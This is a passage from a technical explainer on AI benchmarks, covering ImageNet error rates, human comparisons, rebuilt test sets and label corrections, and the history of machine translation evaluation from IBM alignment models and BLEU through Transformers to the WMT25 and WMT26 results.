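| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |
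| 2015 | Microsoft (residual networks) | Networks of up to 152 layers | 3.57% |

When the open letter appeared in January 2015, its signers had seen the error fall by three-quarters in four years.

AlexNet's error sometimes appears as 15.3%, which is the result for entries the Toronto team trained with additional images from ImageNet's autumn 2011 release. The 16.4% result used only the contest's own training data, so it is the better figure to compare with the other winners. The runner-up's error was 26.2%, so AlexNet's like-for-like lead was 9.8 points rather than 10.9.

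### What was new in AlexNet

Convolutional networks existed before AlexNet. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train one to read handwritten postcodes. AlexNet was much larger, with five convolutional layers and 60 million weights, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

Three choices made a network of that size practical. The team wrote fast code for graphics chips. They used rectifiers instead of the older S-shaped functions, which flatten out for large inputs and leave gradient descent almost no slope to follow. To keep the network from memorising its training images, they also used a new method called dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that no unit can rely on particular others being present.

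ImageNet's size also mattered. Hestness and colleagues found that networks did little better than guessing with fewer than about 25 training images per class, and ImageNet offered about 1,200. AlexNet fits the letter's explanation closely, since the mathematical framework was decades old and the data and computing power were recent.

Other teams switched almost at once. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. Participation also grew, from 21 teams in the previous three years combined to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. This is a very clear case of researchers changing methods because of results on a shared test.

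### How residual networks became so deep

More layers allow more complex features, but very deep networks were hard to train. If each layer multiplies the size of a signal by 0.8, only about a thousandth of it is left after 30 layers. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, calculated how large the starting weights should be to prevent this. For a filter with *n* inputs, they drew the weights at random with a standard deviation of

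√(2 / *n*)

The factor of 2 compensates for the rectifier, which throws away half of the signal on average. These starting weights made it possible to train a 30-layer network on which the previous method had stalled completely. But the 30-layer network's top prediction was wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for a 14-layer network.

The same team solved this problem later in 2015. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) point out that a deeper network should never have to do worse on its training data than a shallower one, because it could copy the shallower network and have the extra layers pass their input along unchanged. Yet the deeper networks had higher error even on the training images, so the cause was gradient descent failing to find this solution rather than memorisation.

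Their remedy was to make "do nothing" easy. They added a connection that carries the input *x* around a group of layers and adds it to the output:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

The layers now have to learn only *F*, the change to make to *x*. If no change is useful, gradient descent can push the weights towards zero. The connection adds no weights and almost no computation, which makes for a clean experiment:

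| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the connections | 27.9% | 28.5% |
| With them | 27.9% | 25.0% |

These figures are the percentages of first guesses that were wrong. The connections made no difference to the shallower network. The deeper network did slightly worse than the shallower one without them, but almost three percentage points better with them. The largest version had 152 layers and still needed less computation than VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014. A combination of several residual networks won the 2015 contest.

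### Where the human error rate came from

To compare the winning systems with humans, Russakovsky and colleagues showed people a test image next to the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs for each class, and asked for five choices. Untrained people found this extremely hard because they often didn't know the right class was on the list, so the published figures come from two annotators who practised first.

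| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The "human" error rate on ImageNet comes from one well-practised person who labelled about one image a minute. GoogLeNet's error rate in 2014 was already far lower than the second annotator's. Almost half of that annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the correct class, and more practice would probably have reduced them.

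Early in 2015, the Microsoft team's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human annotator's 5.1%. The difference is too small to mean much. The annotator labelled 1,500 images, so the 95% interval around 5.1% runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%, and a lead of 0.16 points amounts to two or three images. The 4.94% also came from six networks combined, and the best single network had an error of 5.71%. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%. That comparison favours people, since somebody would still have to know which annotator to believe, but it shows how much the result depends on what one compares.

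The types of mistake are more informative than the totals. Confusions between similar species or breeds made up 37% of the first annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. ImageNet has well over 100 breeds of dog, so the score partly measures knowledge of dogs. Another 24% of the annotator's errors occurred because the annotator didn't think of the correct class. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, were involved in 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. GoogLeNet also had trouble with filtered photos, drawings and toys.

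Kaiming He and colleagues claimed only that their system outperformed people on this dataset, not in general. They wrote that machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects that any person would recognise. Their system made no errors in 113 classes but missed 49% of the letter openers.

Five years later, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three of them first judged which of 72 networks' predictions on about 40,000 images were acceptable, consulting a dog-show judge on the hardest breeds. Five of them then trained for the task and gave one guess for each of 2,000 images. A guess counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

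All five people did better than the networks of early 2015, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Only the newest networks of 2020 matched the best person. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, that person was right more than 99% of the time and the best network 95% of the time. All five had co-written the study, and three had seen the test images while reviewing labels, then avoided them for six months. Memory can't explain the result, because the highest scorer on the original images was one of the two who had never seen them.

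By this measure the 2015 claim was about five years early. The systems did get there, at least for the average over all classes.

### The rebuilt test set

By 2019 researchers had been adjusting their networks to the same ImageNet images for almost a decade. If the networks were overfitted to those images, they should do worse on new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set to check this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

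The researchers took new photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and followed the original instructions for Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share of them who selected it is called its selection frequency. The researchers included some original ImageNet images in the grids to measure their selection frequencies too, then chose ten new pictures per class with matching frequencies, for 10,000 in total.

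The share of first guesses that were correct fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for every network. It fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best network and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

The ranking, however, barely changed. One can predict a network's new accuracy from its old one with a straight line:

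new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The drop could have had three causes. The first is chance, but with 10,000 images it accounts for about a point at most. The second is overfitting to the old images. If that were the cause, the later networks, which came after more years of tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less, since the slope of 1.11 means that each point gained on the old test came with about 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowered every network's accuracy by the same amount, but there was no sign of the usual kind.

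That leaves a difference between the two sets of images. To see how much the choice of images matters, the researchers made two more test sets from the same pool:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

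The researchers had checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels, so a seemingly minor choice of method made a difference of 14 points, about as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks since AlexNet.

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why the ranking survived. Each network has a skill *s*, each image has a difficulty *τ*, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls equally for every network. The actual drops were close, at 0.36 for the best network and 0.31 for AlexNet, though their accuracies were 26 points apart.

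### Why were the new images harder?

The new images were supposed to match the old ones in difficulty, so the matching must have gone wrong. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) identified the small number of workers per image as a likely cause.

They compare it to sorting coins. Suppose one pile contains only trick coins that always land heads, and another only fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time, their results will match those of the trick coins. But on the next ten flips, these fair coins will average five heads.

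The pool of Flickr pictures was like the second pile. It contained many doubtful images, while ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs out. Some doubtful pictures got high marks from ten workers by luck and entered the new test set as matches for clearer ones. In the researchers' simplified model, *n* workers judge each image, and *α* and *β* describe how the true selection frequencies are spread across the pool. The share of the new set that still resembles the unfiltered pool is then

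(*α* + *β*) / (*n* + *α* + *β*)

If *α* and *β* are both 2, that is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 people judge each image. Recht's team had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. Engstrom's team measured 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

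This explains most of the drop, but it doesn't excuse the networks. The people in Shankar's study labelled images from both sets, and the difference hardly affected them:

| | Original images | Rebuilt set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a residual network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 points |
| Best network of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Most accurate person on the original images | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

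(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.) The best network had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, about a thousand times as many as ImageNet provides, and it still lost almost six points. Engstrom's team shows how harder images got into the new set, and Shankar and colleagues show that this mild distribution shift made classification harder for machines but barely affected people.

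The contest results are good evidence that one network is better than another and that the field was improving. They are much weaker evidence of what a network's error rate would be outside the test. A buyer who expected a 3.57% error rate on new photographs would have been too optimistic, even for photographs from the same website.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a system fail. An attacker can find one with backpropagation, which training uses to calculate how to change the weights to lower the loss. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and calculates how to change each pixel to raise the loss.

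The changes can be tiny because there are so many of them. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attacker shifts each value by one brightness level in the direction that favours a wrong answer, the effects add up. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of values. If all values mattered equally and the network responded in proportion to small changes, the deliberate shifts would have about 390 times the effect of typical random noise. Real networks are more complicated, but they also withstand random changes far better than deliberate ones.

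The 2015 research agenda treats small pixel changes that fool a classifier as a security problem, because an attacker has to make them. The rebuilt test set lowered accuracy without an attacker. Recht and colleagues checked whether a defence against the first problem would help with the second, using a network trained to resist small pixel changes on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures. On a rebuilt version of that test, the network lost as much accuracy as an ordinary network with the same original score would have. One network can't settle the matter, but the result suggests that engineers may have to solve the two problems separately.

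### Shortcut learning

A network can also classify an image correctly by relying on something other than the object itself. If most training photographs of boathouses include a lake, a network can lower its loss by detecting lakes. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Ordinary test scores don't reveal it, because most test photographs of boathouses include lakes too. The shortcut fails only when the background changes or, in radiology, when a network that has learned to recognise one hospital's scanner is given images from another hospital.

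Russakovsky and colleagues found hints of this in the contest itself. The best systems were very good at naming the largest things in the dataset, such as mosques and boathouses, but unusually bad at locating them in the picture. The researchers concluded that distinctive backgrounds made these classes easier to name.

In a more recent test, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*) removed the background from ImageNet pictures and showed several models only the largest labelled object in each. The accuracy of EVA-02, the best of the specialised image classifiers they tested, fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. Gemma 4, a Google LLM that accepts images, fell less, from 75.4% to 69.8%. When they used every labelled object, including small ones at the edge of the scene, Gemma 4 did slightly better than EVA-02, with 59.7% against 58.0%.

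These figures are an upper limit on the effect of backgrounds, because a tight crop also changes the size and framing of the object, and the specialised classifiers had trained on whole photographs. Using the background is also sometimes reasonable. For example, people recognise a few barely visible feathers as a quill because there is a hand next to them.

### Correcting the labels

ImageNet's labels were less reliable than its organisers thought. In 2014 they estimated that about 0.3% of the test images in their sample had a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images, on which most papers report accuracy, and reported in August 2026 that about 12% had a wrong label.

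The two estimates come from different images, but most of the gap is probably due to method. The 2014 estimate came from studying the mistakes of one person and one network, each allowed five guesses, so a wrong label would go unnoticed if it was among the guesses. In 2026, seven trained annotators examined every image, one group of related classes at a time, with suggestions from several models. They traced one photo labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled it as a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical.

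Pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes make up 3.8% of the set and account for about a third of the wrong labels. Another 33.3% of the images have several valid labels. Earlier studies had put this share at between 11% and 22%. The new figure is higher partly because the annotators at first tried to label everything they could find. They later labeled only objects a viewer would notice immediately, because the number of labels had come to depend on how hard each annotator looked.

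Correct labels help some models far more than others:

| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal LLM | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal LLM | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal LLM | 69.5% | 74.9% |

The supervised models, which learned the classes from ImageNet's own training images, gained at most 1.2 points. The multimodal LLMs, which accept pictures as well as text, gained 5 to 6 points. All these figures are for a single guess and exclude pictures with no valid label. Scores on the corrected labels are not comparable with the accuracies published over the past decade, because any valid answer counts as correct.

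EVA-02 gains almost nothing under the new rule, even though it is more lenient, because the model loses credit elsewhere. The published counts imply that EVA-02 gave the official wrong answer on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images that have a wrong official label and also a right one. Speech recognisers similarly reproduced errors in the VoxPopuli transcripts. EVA-02 could have done this without seeing the test, since the training images came from the same process and probably contain the same kinds of mistake. Where an image has a single valid label and the official one is wrong, EVA-02 is right 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%.

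### Specialised classifiers and multimodal LLMs in 2026

On corrected labels, the best specialised classifier in the comparison is right about 91% of the time and the best multimodal LLM about 78%. The 78% figure may already be out of date, because GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. For comparison, AlexNet's first guess was right 56.5% of the time on the original labels.

Part of the remaining gap depends on how one asks the LLM to classify an image. A supervised classifier can answer only with one of the 1,000 classes, while an LLM can write anything. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of handling this difference with GPT-4o on 625 classes, mostly leaving out animals that are hard to tell apart. When GPT-4o described the picture freely and software matched the description to the nearest class, it scored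 77.6% on corrected labels. When the researchers gave it the full list of classes and matched any answer outside the list in the same way, it scored 82.4%. That is higher than GPT-5.4's score in the table, but only because the classes were easier. EVA-02 scored 90.0% on the same images.

Many published tests instead offer four choices, which makes the task much easier. Accuracy is 10 to 15 points lower when the three wrong choices are ones that a classifier tends to confuse with the right one than when they are random. This helps explain why some studies found multimodal LLMs about as good as older image models and others found them much worse.

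Multimodal LLMs have also become useful for checking the benchmark. Kisel and colleagues took difficult images on which GPT-4o and their trained annotators disagreed, and asked the annotators to review the answers without knowing which were GPT-4o's. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in about half the cases. The team now routinely shows annotators such suggestions. This catches errors that people miss, but it may also shift the labels towards the answers that multimodal LLMs tend to give, and the same labels are then used to score those models.

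## Machine translation

The German sentence "Ich habe die Bank am Fluss gestrichen" shows some of the difficulties of machine translation. It means "I painted the bench by the river", but the word order is "I have the bench by-the river painted", so four words separate the two parts of the verb. "Bank" can also mean a financial bank. Only the last word, which here means "painted", makes a bench much more likely.

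### Word alignment and phrase tables

IBM's noisy-channel method needs the probability that an English sentence would turn into a given foreign one. Parliamentary records supply pairs of sentences, but they don't mark which word corresponds to which. In 1993 the IBM group published five models that learn these links, called alignments. The simplest assumes that each foreign word comes from one English word and that every alignment is equally likely in advance. For German, the probability of a sentence and an alignment is then proportional to

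*t*(*g*₁ | *e*₁) × *t*(*g*₂ | *e*₂) × … × *t*(*g*ₘ | *e*ₘ)

where *g*ⱼ is the *j*th German word, *e*ⱼ is the English word linked to it, and *t* is the probability of that word translation.

If engineers knew the alignments, they could find *t* by counting, and if they knew *t*, they could work out the likely alignments. The training algorithm starts by treating all translations as equally likely, then alternates between the two calculations. Suppose the data consist of two pairs, "die Bank" with "the bench" and "die Tür" with "the door".

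1. At first "Bank" is equally likely to come from "the" or "bench", so each link counts as a half.
2. "The" appears in both pairs and shares its probability among three German words. Counting the links gives *t*(Bank | the) = 1/4 and *t*(Bank | bench) = 1/2.
3. "Bank" is now twice as likely to come from "bench" as from "the", so the link to "bench" counts as 2/3, and *t*(Bank | bench) rises to 4/7.

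Further rounds bring it close to 1. The program has learned a dictionary entry from nothing but paired sentences.

From about 2003, most systems translated short phrases instead of single words. Engineers aligned the words in millions of sentence pairs, extracted every matching pair of phrases and stored them with their frequencies. With invented probabilities, part of such a phrase table might look like this:

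| German | English | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| die Bank | the bank | 0.7 |
| die Bank | the bench | 0.2 |
| am Fluss | by the river | 0.5 |
| gestrichen | painted | 0.4 |
| gestrichen | deleted | 0.4 |

The program divided the German sentence into phrases, chose a translation for each and tried different orders. It scored the results by combining the phrase probabilities with a language model and a penalty for moving phrases far from their original positions. It translated phrases such as "am Fluss" well. But "the bank by the river" is ordinary English, so the language model doesn't correct the wrong choice for "Bank", and "gestrichen" lies outside the phrase. To get "I painted", the program also has to move the last word next to "habe", which lowers the score because of the penalty.

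Google Translate still worked this way in January 2015, when the open letter appeared. The first strong results from neural translation were only four months old. The "remarkable successes" in translation that people used were therefore statistical systems, and the largest improvements came after the letter.

### How BLEU scores a translation

Human ratings are too slow for a researcher who wants to test a new idea every hour. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the machine's output also occur in a human translation.

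A simple count of matching words is easy to exploit. If the human translation is "the cat is on the mat" and the system outputs "the" seven times, all seven words occur in the human translation, so the score is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count for each word at the number of times it appears in the human translation. "The" appears there twice, so the score falls to 2/7.

BLEU applies the same rule to sequences of one, two, three and four words. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the clipped shares, then

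BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The factor *B* keeps a system from scoring well with a very short output. For an output of *c* words and a human translation of *r* words, *B* is exp(1 − *r*/*c*) when the output is shorter and 1 otherwise. Researchers usually calculate the shares over a whole test set and multiply the result by 100.

The weakness is that the same meaning can be worded in many ways. "I painted the bank by the river" shares six of its seven words with the human translation of the German example but names the wrong object. "I gave the riverside bench a coat of paint" is correct but shares only three of its nine words.

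Such accidents partly cancel out over thousands of sentences when the systems are similar, but less so when the systems are of different kinds. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed to a US government evaluation in which the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU score.

### Attention and Google's system of 2016

The encoder–decoder networks now common in speech recognition came from translation. In September 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google reported that a combination of these networks scored 34.8 BLEU on English-to-French translation, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. Each encoder compressed the whole sentence into one fixed-size list of numbers, and the decoder produced the translation from that list. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio found that this compression worked badly for long sentences and proposed attention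 as a remedy that same month.

With attention, the encoder keeps a separate vector *h*ⱼ for every source word. Before writing the *i*th word of the translation, the decoder gives each source word a relevance score, and softmax turns the scores into weights *α*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The decoder then uses the weighted average Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ to choose the word. When it writes "painted", it can give most of the weight to "habe" and "gestrichen", however far apart they are. The weights serve the same purpose as IBM's alignments, but gradient descent learns them along with the rest of the network.

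Google put a large network of this kind into service in 2016, starting with Chinese to English. The company reported that it reduced translation errors by 60% on average compared with the phrase-based system. That figure came from people who rated translations of about 500 sentences per language pair, on a scale from 0 to 6. Four of the six pairs show how it worked:

| | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Reported reduction |
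|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% |

The percentages in the last column show how much of the gap in raters' scores between the phrase-based system and human translators the neural system closed. They are not based on counts of errors. For Chinese to English, the share is (4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694), or 60%. This is a very large improvement for a single change of method, but the measure treats human translation as perfect, and the raters saw isolated and fairly simple sentences.

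### The Transformer

Google's 2016 network was recurrent, meaning that it processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before. Graphics chips are fast because they do many calculations at once, so the network left much of their power unused. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, removed the recurrence and built a translation network, the Transformer, mainly from attention.

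In a Transformer, the words of a sentence also attend to one another. The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what the word needs from the others, the key what it can be matched on, and the value the information it passes along. If the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, then

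Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *d* is the number of entries in each key. The product *QK*ᵀ compares every query with every key, and softmax turns each word's results into weights.

Suppose *d* is 4 and the query for "Bank" gives products of 0 with "die", 2 with "Fluss" and 4 with "gestrichen". Dividing by √4 gives 0, 1 and 2, and softmax gives weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The new vector for "Bank" then contains mostly information from "gestrichen", which later layers can use to translate "Bank" as "bench".

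Dividing by √*d* keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has a standard deviation of √*d*. With 64 entries that is 8, and a word whose dot product is 8 higher than another's would get about 3,000 times the weight. Softmax is almost flat at such extremes, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

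A Transformer runs several such calculations in parallel in each layer, so one can capture grammar while another captures meaning. It also adds information about each word's position, since the formula would otherwise ignore word order.

The largest version of the Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English to German, more than two points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. The reduction in training computation proved more important than the higher score because it allowed engineers to build much larger networks.

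### Retesting the 2018 parity claim

In 2018, Microsoft claimed human parity in Chinese-to-English news translation, meaning that scores for its system's translations and for human translations did not differ significantly. Bilingual crowd workers gave the scores, rating one sentence at a time. Microsoft published its translations, and two groups used them to repeat the comparison under different conditions.

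Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators which version they preferred, first for single sentences and then for whole documents. For adequacy, which is how well a translation conveys the meaning, and fluency, which is how natural it sounds, the results were:

| | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
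| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The first row is consistent with Microsoft's result, since a difference that size could easily be due to chance. With whole documents, the preference for human translation became statistically significant. The translators preferred the human versions for fluency even in single sentences, so the choice of raters and questions also mattered.

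Some translation errors are noticeable only when a rater reads the whole document. Suppose the sentence about the bench is followed by "Sie ist noch nass" ("It is still wet"). "Bank" is feminine in German, so the pronoun is "sie", which often means "she". A system that translates each sentence separately may write "She is still wet", and a rater who sees only that sentence has no reason to object. In the news articles, Läubli and colleagues found that the machine had translated the name of the same service in several different ways.

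Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test had started out as English news, which people had translated into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the original language, so translating it back is easier. When Toral's group used only texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine translations. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and distinguished more clearly between human and machine translations. The human translations contained notable errors, which had made parity easier to reach.

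Microsoft's result was probably right for the test Microsoft used, but it did not show that the system could translate a news article as well as a good professional. Part of the disagreement, as with Switchboard, was about which humans to compare the system with. The format of the test also hid some of the machine's errors. The annual WMT evaluation now uses texts written in the source language and shows raters each segment within its document.

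### Translation by a large language model

An LLM can translate a whole document at once, so it can use a noun such as "bench" in one sentence to translate the pronoun in the next. Users can also tell it to sound informal or to follow a company's glossary. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) write in *North Small Translate* that the field has "almost fully transitioned" to LLMs. The paper describes a translation model from the Canadian company Cohere that has 218 billion weights and uses 25 billion of them for each token.

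Cohere started from a pretrained LLM and trained it further in five steps. An LLM judge scored the translations after each one:

| Step | What it does | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General fine-tuning | Teaches the model to follow instructions and adds languages | 71.3 |
| 2. Translation fine-tuning | Uses mostly machine-made examples of good translations | 76.2 |
| 3. Learning from corrections | Makes corrected translations more probable than the model's own flawed drafts | 80.1 |
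| 4. Reinforcement learning | Rewards translations that an LLM judge rates highly | 80.0 |
| 5. Brief repair | Repeats step 3 for a few problem cases | 81.8 |

In the third step, one model marked the errors in a draft and another corrected them, for up to ten rounds. The fourth step made translations worse in a few languages with little data, because the judge was weak in those languages.

After the first step, the model translated over 90% of the training documents without major errors. More text of the same kind would have improved it little, so the team kept only documents that were difficult for the model. This qualifies the scaling curves of 2017, in which every added example came from the same mixture. Once a system handles most of that mixture well, the choice of examples can matter more than their number.

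An LLM judge produced both the reward and the scores in the table, so the gains are weaker evidence than gains in human ratings would be. Automatic measures can also disagree widely. In Cohere's comparison, its model scored 15 points above Google Translate with an LLM judge and 0.2 points below it with a trained scoring model, though the test sets differed.

### Human and machine translations at WMT25

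*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation of 60 systems. The organisers used automatic scores to choose about 18 systems for each of 16 language pairs, then had people rate them alongside a human translation. For most pairs, the raters marked each error as minor or major and gave every segment a score from 0 to 100. The organisers grouped together systems whose scores did not differ significantly.

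| | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 87.2 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 |

Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is credited with reaching the top group in 14 of 16 pairs, but that count compares it only with other machine systems. In the official rankings, human translations were clearly ahead of Gemini in 5 of the 15 pairs, and Gemini matched or beat them in the other 10.

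Gemini's win in translating English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, means almost nothing. The model scored 9.8 and the human translator 9.6, both close to the bottom of the scale, and the raters hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.17 between their scores.

The third column of the table shows how misleading automatic scores can be. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system based on Tencent's Hunyuan models, ranked first on automatic scores in 15 of the 16 language pairs, including every pair in the table, but human raters gave it sole first place in none. Its developers had used an automatic metric and an LLM judge as rewards in training, and WMT's automatic ranking relied on similar measures. The score of 3.2, for Egyptian Arabic, is an extreme case. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead, and most automatic measures don't detect the wrong variety.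 The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that use such measures to choose among their own outputs.

It is harder to say whether Gemini really translates better than professionals in ten language pairs. WMT pays professional translators, but their work doesn't go through the checks a publisher would apply. The raters may also miss errors. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists examined 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. WMT's raters had marked only 12% of the errors that one linguist marked, while a second linguist found 47% of them. Human translation did unusually badly in English to Russian, perhaps partly because raters missed subtle errors in the machines' fluent output.

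However, better rating methods don't always put human translation back ahead of machines. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tested a more detailed method on eight sets of translations from WMT24, one of them human. In one comparison, the method distinguished all eight sets, while WMT's ratings had separated them into only four groups. The machine translations still scored higher than the human one on accuracy.

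The year before, human translations had reached the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024). The fall to 6 of 15 suggests machines improved, but the organisers had also changed the language pairs and deliberately chosen harder texts.

### The human ratings from WMT26

WMT changed its evaluation method again in 2026. WMT (2026) planned for raters to compare translations side by side and judge every submitted system except broken ones, so automatic scores would no longer decide which systems people saw. The organisers also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking.

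*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the rankings from the released ratings, more than 100,000 judgements in all. Translations that people made from scratch came first. Those that people made by correcting a machine's draft came eighth when every segment counted equally, behind six competing systems, but second when every document counted equally. The two rankings differ because each spoken recording is a document with a single segment, while a software document can have 37 segments. Counting by document therefore gives much more weight to speech, where machines are weaker.

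Human translations were available for only 6 of the 16 language pairs in the analysis. In three of these, English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, people had already beaten every machine the year before. WMT had also given its translators new instructions. The newer result therefore doesn't show that people have overtaken machines again since 2025, but it does show that expert translators still outperform the best systems in some major languages, including Japanese and German.

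Kanojia's group saw more directly how automatic scores fail, because it had used such scores to help choose its contest entries from the translations of seven model families. Google's MetricX, a widely used scoring model, gave TranslateGemma the best average of the seven. But human raters gave the TranslateGemma translations that the group submitted an average of 54.1 out of 100, compared with 80.9 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the seven families, the rank correlation between MetricX and the human scores was 0.07, or practically zero. Metrics that don't use a human translation also sometimes gave high scores to fluent text in the wrong language.

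LLM judges can fail in a different way. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) built a judge that ranked corrected machine translations best, with an average rank of 1.3, and translations from scratch in the middle, at 13.3. They suggested that the judge might be rewarding polish or penalising freer translations. The human ratings favour the second explanation, because people rated the translations from scratch highest.

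In both years' evaluations, speech was also harder to translate than text. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots. Part of the difficulty in 2025 probably came from speech recognition, because many systems translated automatic transcripts that contained errors.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

In September 2026 a large group of researchers completed the first version of the Last Translation Benchmark, a test made entirely of sentences that machines translate badly (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). It has 3,456 items, about 95% of them text, in 109 languages. Volunteers wrote each item and a correct translation, looked at the output of up to ten models, and wrote rules that a good translation must satisfy. The project accepted an item only if all but two of the models broke at least one rule and a second contributor agreed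 that the item was fair.

For example, a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" should not use the feminine word for nurses, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all did. Another item is the Italian for "How do you say 'formaggio' in English?" Most models translated "formaggio" too, producing "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer.

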